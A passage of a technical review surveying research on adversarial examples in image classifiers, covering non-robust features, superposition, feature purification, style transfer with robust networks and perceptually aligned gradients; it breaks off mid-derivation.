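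The same researchers added a single wave pattern of fixed strength to each CIFAR-10 image and measured how classifiers responded. An ordinary network made many errors except at the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest ones. Training on images with random noise had a similar effect. Both methods seem to make a network ignore fine detail and rely more on the image's broad layout.

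That should help with corruptions that mostly alter fine detail, such as noise and blur, and hurt with those that alter broad areas, such as fog. Gilmer and Hendrycks wrote that adversarial training cuts accuracy in fog from 85.7% to 55.3%. This looks like a slip, because Yin and colleagues give those figures for the most severe loss of contrast. Their tables, which average over five levels of severity, show the effect on several corruptions:

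| CIFAR-10 test images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% |
| Average of all corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% |

Adversarial training reduces accuracy in fog by less than the comment suggests, and about half of that loss also occurs on clear images. For reduced contrast, the average loss is smaller than the loss on unmodified images. Adversarial training therefore changes which corruptions a network can handle, and by this simple average it helps slightly.

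Frequency doesn't fully explain robustness, either. Yin and colleagues trained a network with random noise that had the same mix of frequencies as fog, expecting it to handle fog better, but its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggested that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because natural images consist mostly of low frequencies. Non-robust features also aren't limited to fine detail. The perturbations that fool an ordinary network contain more high frequencies than photographs do, but the network is also vulnerable at lower frequencies, so defences that compress images to remove fine detail fail. Attacks on an adversarially trained network mostly change low frequencies, and Yin and colleagues suggested that this may be why people find such networks' input gradients meaningful.

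Gilmer and Hendrycks also thought that adversarial examples should not surprise anyone, given how badly networks handle random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) had made that argument quantitative in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. If a linear classifier misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image, made by adding noise of standard deviation 0.1 to each value, the nearest misclassified image must lie at an ℓ2 distance of 0.23. The noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image lie about 5.5 away, more than twenty times as far, because random noise spreads over all 3,072 values and only a small part of it points towards the boundary. Ford and colleagues found that real networks come close to this relationship between the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

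Engstrom and colleagues agreed that researchers should study much more than small ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations. They took the high-frequency result as support for their view, because it is another case of networks learning from patterns that mean nothing to people. But they pointed out that most researchers had also seen errors on noisy inputs as a defect that better models would remove. Linking adversarial examples to noise does not explain why networks are sensitive to noise, and useful non-robust features are one possible reason.

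### Robust networks and painting styles

Reiichiro Nakano's comment connected non-robust features to style transfer, a technique that redraws a photograph in the style of a painting. A program repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to match the photograph's activations in some layers of a trained classifier, which preserves the content, and statistics of the painting's activations in other layers, which reproduces the style. The technique worked well with VGG, an older network design, but poorly with ResNets, and nobody had established why.

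Nakano noticed that in the comparison of five designs, VGG had learned the least from a ResNet-50's adversarial perturbations. If VGG uses fewer non-robust features, matching its activations should change an image visibly. With a ResNet, style transfer could match the activations through invisible changes and leave the picture looking wrong. In *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, Nakano (2019) tested this by replacing the weights of an ordinary ResNet-50 with those of an adversarially trained one and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. The pictures were much better, though they had more noise and artefacts than VGG's. Nakano judged them by eye and picked the best picture for each network from a small range of settings.

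Nakano was not convinced that this solved the puzzle. VGG is only slightly more robust than a ResNet, and AlexNet, which is more robust than either, had a reputation for failing at style transfer. Engstrom and colleagues found that AlexNet does work if one uses its early layers. They also found that the choice of network matters for the style and hardly at all for the content. Since the style comes from particular layers, they measured the robustness of each layer $f$ and not only that of the final answer:

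$$R(f) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x_1}\big[\max_{x'}\|f(x') - f(x_1)\|_2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x_1,x_2}\big[\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|_2\big]}$$

The numerator is the largest change in the layer's output that a small perturbation of an image $x_1$ can cause. The denominator is the typical difference between the outputs for two unrelated images, so a low value means a robust layer. The first layers of VGG and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet. When the team took the style from a single layer, the robust ResNet gave reasonable results even with its last layer, while VGG and AlexNet worked with early layers but failed with later, less robust ones.

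This pattern fits Nakano's hypothesis better than the robustness of whole networks did, but it is a correlation across a few networks. In *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, Wang, Li and Vasconcelos later proposed a different cause. They argued that the shortcut connections in ResNets concentrate activity in a few activations, which makes the networks worse at style transfer. Robust training evidently compensates for whatever makes ordinary ResNets bad at the task, but robustness may not be what makes VGG good at it.

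### What the participants agreed on

By the end of the discussion, nobody argued that adversarial examples were only bugs or only features. Nakkiran accepted that standard attacks find useful features, and the original team accepted that adversarial examples can also be bugs. This was the first of the team's two "non-claims". The second was that the dataset alone does not make networks fragile. Nakkiran's squares experiment supports this, since the same data produced a robust network after one pass and a fragile one after twenty.

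The participants did not settle how many ordinary adversarial examples are features and how many are bugs. They also had no definition that could sort them. Goh called finding one an open problem, Nakkiran knew of no satisfactory one, and the original team listed it as future work.

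## Later accounts of non-robust features

The fixed-target experiment showed that photographs contain patterns that predict labels and that an invisible perturbation can reverse, but it did not identify those patterns. With the contrast turned up, a perturbation usually looks like static, which could reflect a quirk of how the dataset was collected or a faint but real feature of the photographed object, such as a dog. Some later explanations concern the images, and others concern how networks store what they learn.

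### Small parts of visible things

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) divided features into three types. Type A features are robust and respond to patterns people recognise, such as the shape of a dog. Type B features are non-robust and respond to a small part of such a pattern, such as the texture of the dog's nose. Type C features are also non-robust, but respond to artefacts of the dataset that are unrelated to the visible dog. They called type B features "entangled" with robust ones and hypothesised that ordinary networks learn many of them. Shown without the dog, a change to the nose texture would look as meaningless as a change to an artefact.

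To test this, they evaluated a classifier that uses only non-robust features on images in which only robust features carry information. They trained the classifier on the wrong-label training sets of Ilyas and colleagues. They made the images by rebuilding the CIFAR-10 test set using robust networks as filters, as Ilyas and colleagues had done with the training set. If every non-robust feature were an artefact, the classifier would do no better than chance on these images.

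The classifier trained on random targets correctly classified between 21% and 23% of the rebuilt images, compared with 10% for guessing. Robust feature leakage could account for some of that accuracy, but not for the accuracy of the classifier trained on fixed targets, which was between 11.1% and 14.3%.

This suggests that entangled features exist, but it is weak evidence that they are common. The fixed-target classifier scored only 21.9% on ordinary test images, half of what Ilyas and colleagues had reported. On ImageNet-9, which has the same nine classes as Restricted ImageNet, the scores were 22% to 24%. Springer and colleagues compare these with 11.1% for guessing, which is the right baseline only if the nine classes are equally common, but more than half of the images in Restricted ImageNet are of dogs.

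The evidence from transfer is stronger. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 58.3% of test images rebuilt from another ordinary network's features, but 79.9% of those rebuilt from the features of a network adversarially trained at a small ℓ2 budget of 1/16. Slightly robust features therefore seem to be more widely shared between networks than the most fragile ones. Targeted attacks also transferred better from the slightly robust network. Perturbations made on an ordinary network rarely caused networks of other designs to give the chosen wrong answer, but perturbations made on the slightly robust network did so far more often. If transfer depended mainly on fragile artefacts, removing the most fragile patterns should have made it worse.

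*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) extends a similar idea by proposing that the perturbations themselves contain features people can identify. A mislabelled image would then carry some recognisable evidence for its assigned label, which the paper offers as a partial explanation of the wrong-label experiments. This explanation fits the random-target version of those experiments better than the fixed-target version.

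### Small dense mixtures in the weights

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, traced the fragility to the weights that standard training produces. They modelled an image as $x = Mz + \xi$, where the columns of $M$ are a large dictionary of patterns, $z$ states how much of each pattern the image contains, and $\xi$ is noise. Most entries of $z$ are zero, so each image contains only a few of the patterns. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) summarises the result: after standard training, a hidden neuron's weights consist of one large component, which is a single pattern $M_j$, plus a tiny amount of all the others. In simplified form,

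$$w = M_j + c\sum_{j'\neq j} M_{j'}, \qquad c \text{ small}.$$

The second part is the dense mixture. Suppose there are 10,000 patterns, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other, and $c = 0.01$. An image contains 100 of them, each at a strength of plus or minus 0.1, so its length is 1. If the neuron's own pattern is present, it changes the neuron's response by 0.1. The mixture typically changes it by only about 0.01, because the 100 small terms have random signs and mostly cancel.

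If an attacker adds 0.001 of every pattern, the perturbation has length 0.1, a tenth of the image's length. But all 10,000 terms have the same sign and add up to $0.01 \times 0.001 \times 10{,}000 = 0.1$, so the neuron responds as though its own pattern had appeared.

Ordinary images barely activate the mixture, so standard training does little to remove it. Adversarial training removes it because the attacks are dense and do activate it. For a two-layer network on such data, Allen-Zhu and Li proved that standard training gives an accurate but fragile network, while adversarial training, even with a one-step attack, gives one that withstands every perturbation of the same size. They also proved that no linear classifier can be robust on this task, however it is trained, a result similar to Nakkiran's examples but less contrived.

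In this account, adversarial training keeps most of what each neuron has learned and cleans it up, whereas Ilyas and colleagues described a network that replaces one set of features with another. The two descriptions need not conflict. Every part of the mixture is a real pattern in the data, so a second network could still learn something from a perturbation made of these patterns.

### Changing the learning method

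The networks in the 2019 experiments all learned from labels. For *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Ang Li, Yifei Wang and colleagues tested whether non-robust features stay useful when a network learns without labels. They used an ordinary classifier as the filter to build non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). They then trained networks on these images with three self-supervised methods, which need no labels:

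- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same image.
- Masked image modelling hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise that someone has added to an image.

Finally, they trained a linear classifier, this time with labels, on top of each network's representation and tested it on ordinary photographs. They divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method reaches when trained on ordinary photographs, so a score of 1 means no loss in accuracy.

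On Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust features scored 0.645 when the network learned from labels but 0.141 with the diffusion model, while robust features scored 0.880 and 0.861, respectively. On CIFAR-10, non-robust features scored 0.433 with contrastive learning, and their worst score across all four methods was 0.307. Robust features scored 0.791 with contrastive learning, which was also their worst score.

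Self-supervised networks have non-robust features of their own. A contrastive network trained on non-robust features extracted from another contrastive network reached 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a network trained on the same features with labels reached only 18.7%. Similarly, attacks transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when they shared an architecture.

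The team concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a learning method, not "real" features. The experiments do show that the brittle patterns a network picks up depend on how it learns. The 2019 account of transfer therefore needs an added condition, that both networks learned in the same way.

The word "real" is harder to justify. In the non-robust training sets, an image's visible content is unrelated to its label, and the informative pattern is faint. Masked image modelling and diffusion both train a network to reproduce pixels, and a pattern that changes the pixels by a percent or two contributes almost nothing to the error they reduce. If an image shows a ship but is labelled "frog", a network trained this way will mostly represent the ship, which doesn't help predict the label. The network should therefore score low whether or not the faint pattern is informative.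 The features remain useful by the original definition, since a network that learns from them still recognises real photographs.

The result also puts some pressure on the entanglement account. If non-robust features are mostly fragments of noses and whiskers, one would expect a method that learns to reconstruct noses and whiskers to make some use of them. (Unless the perturbations exaggerate the fragments so much that they no longer resemble the originals, which neither study tested.)

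### Why mislabelled images can teach

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, gave the first proof that a network can learn correct classification from wrongly labelled adversarial examples. It covers two classes, with labels $+1$ and $-1$, and a network with one hidden layer whose training continues indefinitely. If the training images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are nearly at right angles to one another, an earlier theorem shows that the trained network's answer for a new image $z$ is the sign of

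$$f(z) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n\, y_n \langle x_n, z\rangle,$$

where the weights $\lambda_n$ are positive and of similar size. Each training image in effect votes for its own label, and its vote counts for more the more it overlaps with $z$.

Since $f$ is a weighted sum of pixels, the most effective ℓ2 perturbation moves the image along the weights, $\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n$. The perturbation is therefore a faint blend of the entire training set, with the target class added and the other class subtracted. A blend of thousands of photographs has no recognisable content, but it contains information about the classes.

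A second network then trains on the perturbed images with their new labels $y^{\text{adv}}_n$. Kumano and colleagues proved that it decides by the sign of

$$f_{\text{adv}}(z) = \frac{\sum_n \lambda^{\text{adv}}_n\, y^{\text{adv}}_n \langle x_n, z\rangle}{\sum_n \lambda^{\text{adv}}_n} \;+\; \varepsilon\,\frac{f(z)}{\big\|\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n\big\|}.$$

The first term sums the contributions of the original images, each counted with its wrong label. The second is the first network's decision function, multiplied by a positive constant that grows with the perturbation size ε. If the new labels are random, the contributions in the first term mostly cancel. For a test image that overlaps slightly with all the training images, the second term is larger by a factor of order $\sqrt{N}$, so with enough images the new network classifies it as the first network does. The first term can outweigh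 the second for test images that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest.

Real photographs are far from meeting these conditions. For $N$ images of equal length, the theorem behind the voting formula requires the cosine of the angle between any two to be below $1/(3N)$, which is about 0.000007 for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. Even random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.018, and photographs resemble one another much more than random directions do. The proof also covers random labels, but for flipped labels, the two-class counterpart of the fixed targets, Kumano and colleagues had to assume that ordinary classifiers concentrate on non-robust features. The fixed-target experiment was meant to establish something close to this.

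In a follow-up, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) removed the restriction on the images. They proved that, for any data distribution, perturbations contain enough class-specific information for a sufficiently wide two-layer network to generalise from them.

The formula for $f_{\text{adv}}$ also bears on the 2019 disagreement between Wallace and the original team. The second network learns the first network's decision function, so Wallace was right to call the process distillation, at least in this setting. The second network works on real photographs because the first one does. But it learns the function through a perturbation made of training images, as the original team had maintained.

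Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed an explanation in which the perturbations need not contain any information about the classes. In their model, natural images lie on a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values, and a trained network's decision boundary runs almost along the sheet, with shallow dimples. In their example, the boundary passes a distance ε below each image of a cat and ε above each image of guacamole. Moving a cat image straight down by 2ε takes it across the boundary, so the network classifies it as guacamole.

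A second network is then trained on the moved images with their new labels. The former cats are now at a depth of 2ε and labelled "guacamole", so the network will place its boundary ε above them. This is ε below the original sheet, the same position as the first network's boundary, so the second network classifies unmodified cats correctly.

The model explains the fixed-target result using little more than the directions up and down. It has difficulty explaining Nakkiran's non-transferring examples. These also cross the first network's boundary, but a second network trained on them learns almost nothing. If crossing the boundary and relabelling were enough, the second network should have learned from these examples too.

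### Overlapping features

Neural networks seem to represent many more features than their layers have dimensions, which interpretability researchers call superposition. A network can do this by giving features directions that are not quite at right angles. The resulting cross-talk between features, called interference, rarely causes problems because most features are absent from any one input.

A layer with two activations can represent "fur" with the direction $(1, 0)$ and "wheel" with the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. Both directions have length 1, and their inner product, which measures their overlap, is 0.6. Suppose the network measures fur by projecting the activations onto the fur direction, and treats anything below 0.5 as zero. An image with no fur and a wheel of strength 0.5 has the activations $(0.3, 0.4)$. The fur reading is 0.3, so the network correctly ignores it. If an attacker raises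 the wheel's strength to 0.9, the activations become $(0.54, 0.72)$. The fur reading is now 0.54, so the network wrongly detects fur.

The attacker has to change the wheel a good deal when there are only two features, but can make smaller changes when there are many. If 50 features each overlap with fur by 0.1, raising each by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the fur reading. In a linear model where 100 features share 20 dimensions evenly, an attacker with a fixed ℓ2 budget can move any one reading $\sqrt{100/20} \approx 2.2$ times as far as if each feature had its own dimension.

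Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this mechanism in both directions on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Such a network packs in more features when they are rarer in the training data. Across 30 networks with different degrees of packing, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where features pair off in opposite directions along the same line, so their arrangement also matters. Adversarial training reduced the packing in networks trained on equally sparse data. In one such comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one.

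Researchers cannot set or directly measure the amount of superposition in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a much larger set. They reasoned that an autoencoder should reconstruct activations less accurately in a layer with more superposition. For ResNet-18 classifiers trained on ImageNet, the autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately for more robust classifiers. In the last stage of the network, PGD attacks raised the average number of active directions from 126 to 351, which would be expected if the attacks work by activating many interfering features.

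Reduced superposition was the only explanation Gorton and Lewis could think of for why robust networks are easier to reconstruct. But a network that stops using thousands of fine, brittle patterns has fewer features to store, which would also reduce superposition, and its robustness could come from dropping those patterns. The ResNet-18 measurements fit this explanation as well as they fit the claim that reduced superposition causes robustness, so the causal evidence comes only from the toy networks.

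Interference also makes predictions about the shape of an attack, which Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested. In their synthetic task, each input holds numbers that count as evidence for one of $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A linear network has to pass the input through a layer with fewer than $k$ dimensions, so the class directions must overlap. For an attack that pushes class $s$ towards class $t$, the best ℓ2 perturbation changes the evidence for every class $i$ in proportion to

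$$\mathbf{w}_i^{\top}(\mathbf{w}_t - \mathbf{w}_s),$$

where $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the direction for class $i$. Evidence for unrelated classes changes too, if their directions overlap with the ones under attack. The perturbations that PGD found matched this prediction with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, against zero for random directions. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

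The same task helps explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs had independent features, networks with different random initializations arranged their class directions differently, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. When strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred.

For real images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and inserted a narrow layer just before the final classification. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they measured the correlation between how the class directions overlapped and how each attack changed the scores of classes other than its source and target. The correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. It was also low without a narrow layer, unless heavy weight decay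 (a penalty on large weights) had compressed the representation into a few dimensions.

Superposition is hard to defend as a general explanation of adversarial vulnerability if it means overlap between the classes themselves, because ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions for ten classes, and attacks at the usual perturbation budgets still defeat nearly all of them. Overlap among the features of earlier layers may be responsible, but the team studied those layers only in a preliminary way. They claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary, and their experiments support roughly that claim.

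Superposition and feature purification describe almost the same geometry, since a dense mixture in a neuron's weights is an overlap with many other patterns. They differ on why the overlap exists. In feature purification, it is a residue of standard training, so a network can lose it without losing much else. In superposition, it is how the network fits so many features into a layer, so removing it means giving up features or making the network larger, a trade-off that Gorton and Lewis describe as unavoidable. Adversarial training does need larger networks, which favours superposition. But more training data closed most of the accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 without a larger network, which would be hard to explain if capacity were the main constraint.

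### Sorting individual adversarial examples

In 2026 Crawford and colleagues proposed a way to measure, for a single image, whether an attack exploits predictive features or a blind spot of one network. For each network under attack, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting weights. They averaged the four networks' class probabilities on the original image and on its adversarial version, and measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two averages. They then divided this by the typical distance between real images of the two classes involved.

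A score near 1 means that the perturbation affected the other four networks as much as replacing the image with a real photograph of the target class would have. A score near 0 means that it had little effect on them. The team calls these low-scoring perturbations adversarial bugs. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that scored below 0.1. The middle column is for sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights at which small changes to the *weights* do not raise the loss much.

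| ℓ∞ budget | Standard training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

For an ordinary network, most successful attacks at the smallest budget, 1/255, are bugs, while almost none are at the customary 8/255. The bugs still exist at the larger budget, because any perturbation that fits within 1/255 also fits within 8/255. But PGD keeps lowering the loss for its target class after crossing the decision boundary, and with more room it adds patterns that other networks also recognise. The shares describe what PGD finds at each budget, and a different attack could produce a different mix.

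Sharpness-aware minimisation removes many of the bugs but does little about non-robust features. The average ℓ∞ perturbation needed to make both the attacked network and the other networks predict the wrong class was 0.013 (a little over 3/255) for both standard and sharpness-aware training, and 0.051 (13/255) for adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues also plotted the loss around the adversarial images, and found a narrow, sharp minimum around bugs. Around examples that use features, the loss was about as smooth as around ordinary photographs. The two weaknesses therefore seem to respond to different remedies, though adversarial training gives some protection against both.

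Crawford and colleagues expect the two kinds to lie on a continuum. To check its ends, they trained on examples built not to transfer, following Nakkiran's method. Accuracy on real test images was 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones. Between the ends, the score measures whether networks of the same design, trained by the same method on the same images, react alike. Either predictive patterns in the data or a shared arrangement of overlapping features would cause this, and Stevinson and colleagues found that arrangement to be much the same from one random start to the next. A high score therefore rules out a flaw peculiar to one network, but it does not distinguish a non-robust feature of the photographs from interference that all networks of that kind develop.

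## Input gradients of robust classifiers

Adversarial training changes which pixels a network responds to, and this change is visible in the input gradient. Tsipras and colleagues described robust networks' gradients as "human-aligned" based on images of the loss gradient, which they processed only by clipping extreme values and rescaling the rest. Earlier researchers had needed extra techniques, such as averaging gradients over many noisy copies of an image, to get anything recognisable.

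The team also ran PGD with ℓ2 budgets of up to 4.7 on CIFAR-10 networks trained with a budget of 0.314. A budget of 4.7 is enough to change every pixel value by about 8% of its range. PGD started from a test image and increased the loss for the correct label. On an ordinary network, this produced a noisy version of the original, while on a robust network the result often looked like a picture of another class, even though the attack had no target class.

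Following the gradient led to a real change of class, which also makes it less likely that these networks withstood PGD only because their gradients were useless to the attack.

Robust networks, like people, are insensitive to tiny changes in an image, which explains why their input gradients lack the noise seen in those of standard networks. It doesn't explain why the gradients still show recognizable features, since an ℓ2 perturbation budget contains no information about what a dog looks like. Tsipras and colleagues called their experiments "only exploratory".

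### Three effects under one name

Researchers call this property "perceptually aligned gradients". Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, pointed out that the name covers several related effects:

- **Highlighting:** the gradient at a single image picks out the parts that matter for recognising the object and passes over the rest.
- **Generation:** changing an image step by step, along the gradient for a chosen class, produces a picture that resembles that class.
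- **Smoothing:** averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of an image gives a sharper map than the gradient at the image alone.

A network could show one of these properties without another. Highlighting involves one gradient at one real photograph, whereas generation depends on many successive gradients, most of them computed at altered images unlike anything in the training set.

Papers often blur the difference between gradients that highlight meaningful features and gradients that can be used to generate them. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) describe perceptually aligned gradients as ones that people find meaningful, which sounds like highlighting. But they test for the property by running a large targeted attack and looking at the resulting image, which is a test of generation. They judge the image by eye because, they say, no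 quantitative measure of the property exists.

### Robustness from random noise

Aligned gradients could have been a quirk of adversarial training, which uses input gradients at every step. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomised smoothing, a different way to make a classifier robust. It replaces a network $f$ with its average over noisy copies of the input:

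$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+u)\big]$$

Two images that lie close together have nearly the same cloud of noisy copies, so their average scores can't differ much. If the top class has an average score of $p_1$ and the runner-up has $p_2$, no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64. This is a proof that no attack within the radius can work, whereas the evidence for an adversarially trained network is that known attacks fail. (Nobody can compute the average exactly for a deep network, so in practice one samples noisy copies and the guarantee holds with high probability.) A larger σ gives more robustness and less accuracy.

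Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet ResNet-50 at σ = 0.5, having trained the underlying network on images with random noise but never on attacked ones. They then used PGD to search within an ℓ2 distance of 40 from a photograph for the image with the highest average logit for a target class, estimating each gradient from 20 noisy copies. On a typical ImageNet input, a distance of 40 is enough to change every pixel value by about a tenth of its range. The resulting images resembled the target class, much as those from an adversarially trained network did, while an ordinary network produced only grainy noise. At σ = 0.25, the images tended to contain scattered fragments of the target, and at σ = 1, one whole instance.

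So the effect doesn't require adversarial training. Whether robustness itself causes it in smoothed classifiers is less clear. A smoothed classifier's gradient is an average over noisy copies of the input, and such averaging also sharpens an ordinary network's gradient maps. Because the averaging is also what makes the smoothed classifier robust, its effect on the gradients can't be separated from the effect of robustness.

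Similar gradients appear in other settings. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) shows cleaner CIFAR-10 gradient maps for a representation trained to stay informative about its input under attack. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), the gradients of adversarially trained face-recognition models trace the eyes, nose, mouth and contours of the face. The same paper cites evidence that models whose gradients follow the structure of real faces are more vulnerable to model inversion, in which an attacker follows the gradients to reconstruct the face of a person the model was trained to recognise.

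### Distance to the decision boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, replaced judgement by eye with a number. They measured how closely the gradient of the winning class's score, $\nabla\Psi(x)$, matches the image $x$:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla\Psi(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla\Psi(x)\|}$$

For a two-class linear classifier with no constant term, α is the distance from the image to the decision boundary, which is the length of the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the answer. Suppose the weights, and therefore the gradient, are $(3, 4)$ and the image is $(2, 1)$. The inner product is 10 and the weights have length 5, so the distance is $10/5 = 2$. Among all images of the same length, the one pointing in the direction $(3, 4)$ is farthest from the boundary, at a distance of about 2.24. For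 such a classifier, an image of a given length is hard to attack only if the gradient resembles it.

For networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, Etmann and colleagues split each class score into the inner product $\langle x, \nabla\Psi(x)\rangle$ and a remainder that comes from the bias terms. A larger remainder weakens the link between the input's alignment with its gradient and its distance to the decision boundary.

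The link between robustness and gradient alignment was tested on networks made more robust by penalising large input gradients during training. The experiments used 16 networks trained on MNIST and a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on ImageNet with several strengths of the penalty. On both datasets, networks with a greater median distance to the decision boundary also had a greater median alignment, although on MNIST the alignment eventually levelled off. Within a single network, images that were harder to attack also had better-aligned gradients on MNIST, but there was no visible correlation on ImageNet.

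The ImageNet result is weaker than the rising medians suggest, because α ignores the sign of the inner product between image and gradient. The median inner product was about zero, so the gradient opposed the image about as often as it matched it. The spread of the inner products grew with robustness. The linear account therefore describes a tendency across networks but doesn't explain why the gradient for a particular photograph looks like the object in it.

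### Training for aligned gradients

Etmann and colleagues suggested adding a penalty for misaligned gradients to the training loss, and warned that any gain might come from the smaller gradients that such a penalty would also produce. Ganz and colleagues later ran an experiment of this kind with a penalty that depends only on direction:

$$L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \sum_{t}\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x f_t(x),\, g(x,t)\big)\Big]$$

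Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $f_t$ is the logit for class $t$, and $g(x,t)$ is the direction in which the image should change to look more like class $t$. The training set contains no attacked images, so any robustness has to come from the gradients.

Nobody knows the correct $g$, so the team tried several substitutes. The simplest subtracts the current image from a representative of class $t$, which can be one arbitrary training image, the average image of the class, or the nearest image of that class. A more principled version uses a diffusion model, which can estimate how to change a noisy picture to make it more probable. By Bayes' rule,

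$$\nabla_x \log p(t\mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x\mid t) - \nabla_x \log p(x),$$

so subtracting the model's general estimate from its estimate for class $t$ leaves the direction that makes the picture more typical of $t$ in particular.

The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack as the test.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
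|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradients towards one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Training for aligned gradients achieved most of the ℓ2 robustness of adversarial training but reduced standard accuracy more. It outperformed adversarial training when data were scarce. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion version reached 74.79% standard and 65.96% ℓ2 robust accuracy, against 54.99% and 46.04% for ℓ2 adversarial training. Even the class-average version beat adversarial training there, so the extra information from a diffusion model can't fully explain the advantage. Adding the penalty to TRADES on CIFAR-10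 raised ℓ∞ robust accuracy from 43.54% to 45.78% and standard accuracy by 1.5 percentage points.

This is good evidence that shaping input gradients produces robustness, but it is less clear whether the gradients have to mean anything to people. Training on directions such as the one from a photograph of a truck towards one arbitrary photograph of a frog raised ℓ2 robust accuracy from zero to 47%, although such a direction is hardly a perceptual concept. Perhaps it is enough that the gradients for a class point the same way on neighbouring images. Using a fixed pattern of random noise as each class's representative would test this, but the main comparison lacks that control. There is some evidence that meaning to people does matter, since the more realistic targets gave more robustness, and a larger λ gave both more recognisable changes and more robustness.

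### Two ways of measuring distance

None of this explains why training against an ℓ2 attacker should produce recognizable gradients. Ilyas and colleagues proved one explanation for a simple case. Each input in class $y = \pm1$ comes from a normal distribution with mean $y\mu_*$ and covariance $\Sigma_*$. The learner computes maximum likelihood estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ of these parameters and classifies by the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so its input gradient points along $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Because inverting the covariance divides by the variance, directions in which the data hardly vary get large weights.

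The learner in effect uses Mahalanobis distance, which scales each direction by how much the data varies along it, while the attacker's budget is in ℓ2 distance, which weights all directions equally. Attacks are therefore easiest along directions where the data varies very little, as Goh also found for linear features. Three theorems follow from this mismatch.

The first gives the amount by which an attack raises the loss of the ordinary learner. If the attacker pays a price $C$ for longer perturbations, the increase is

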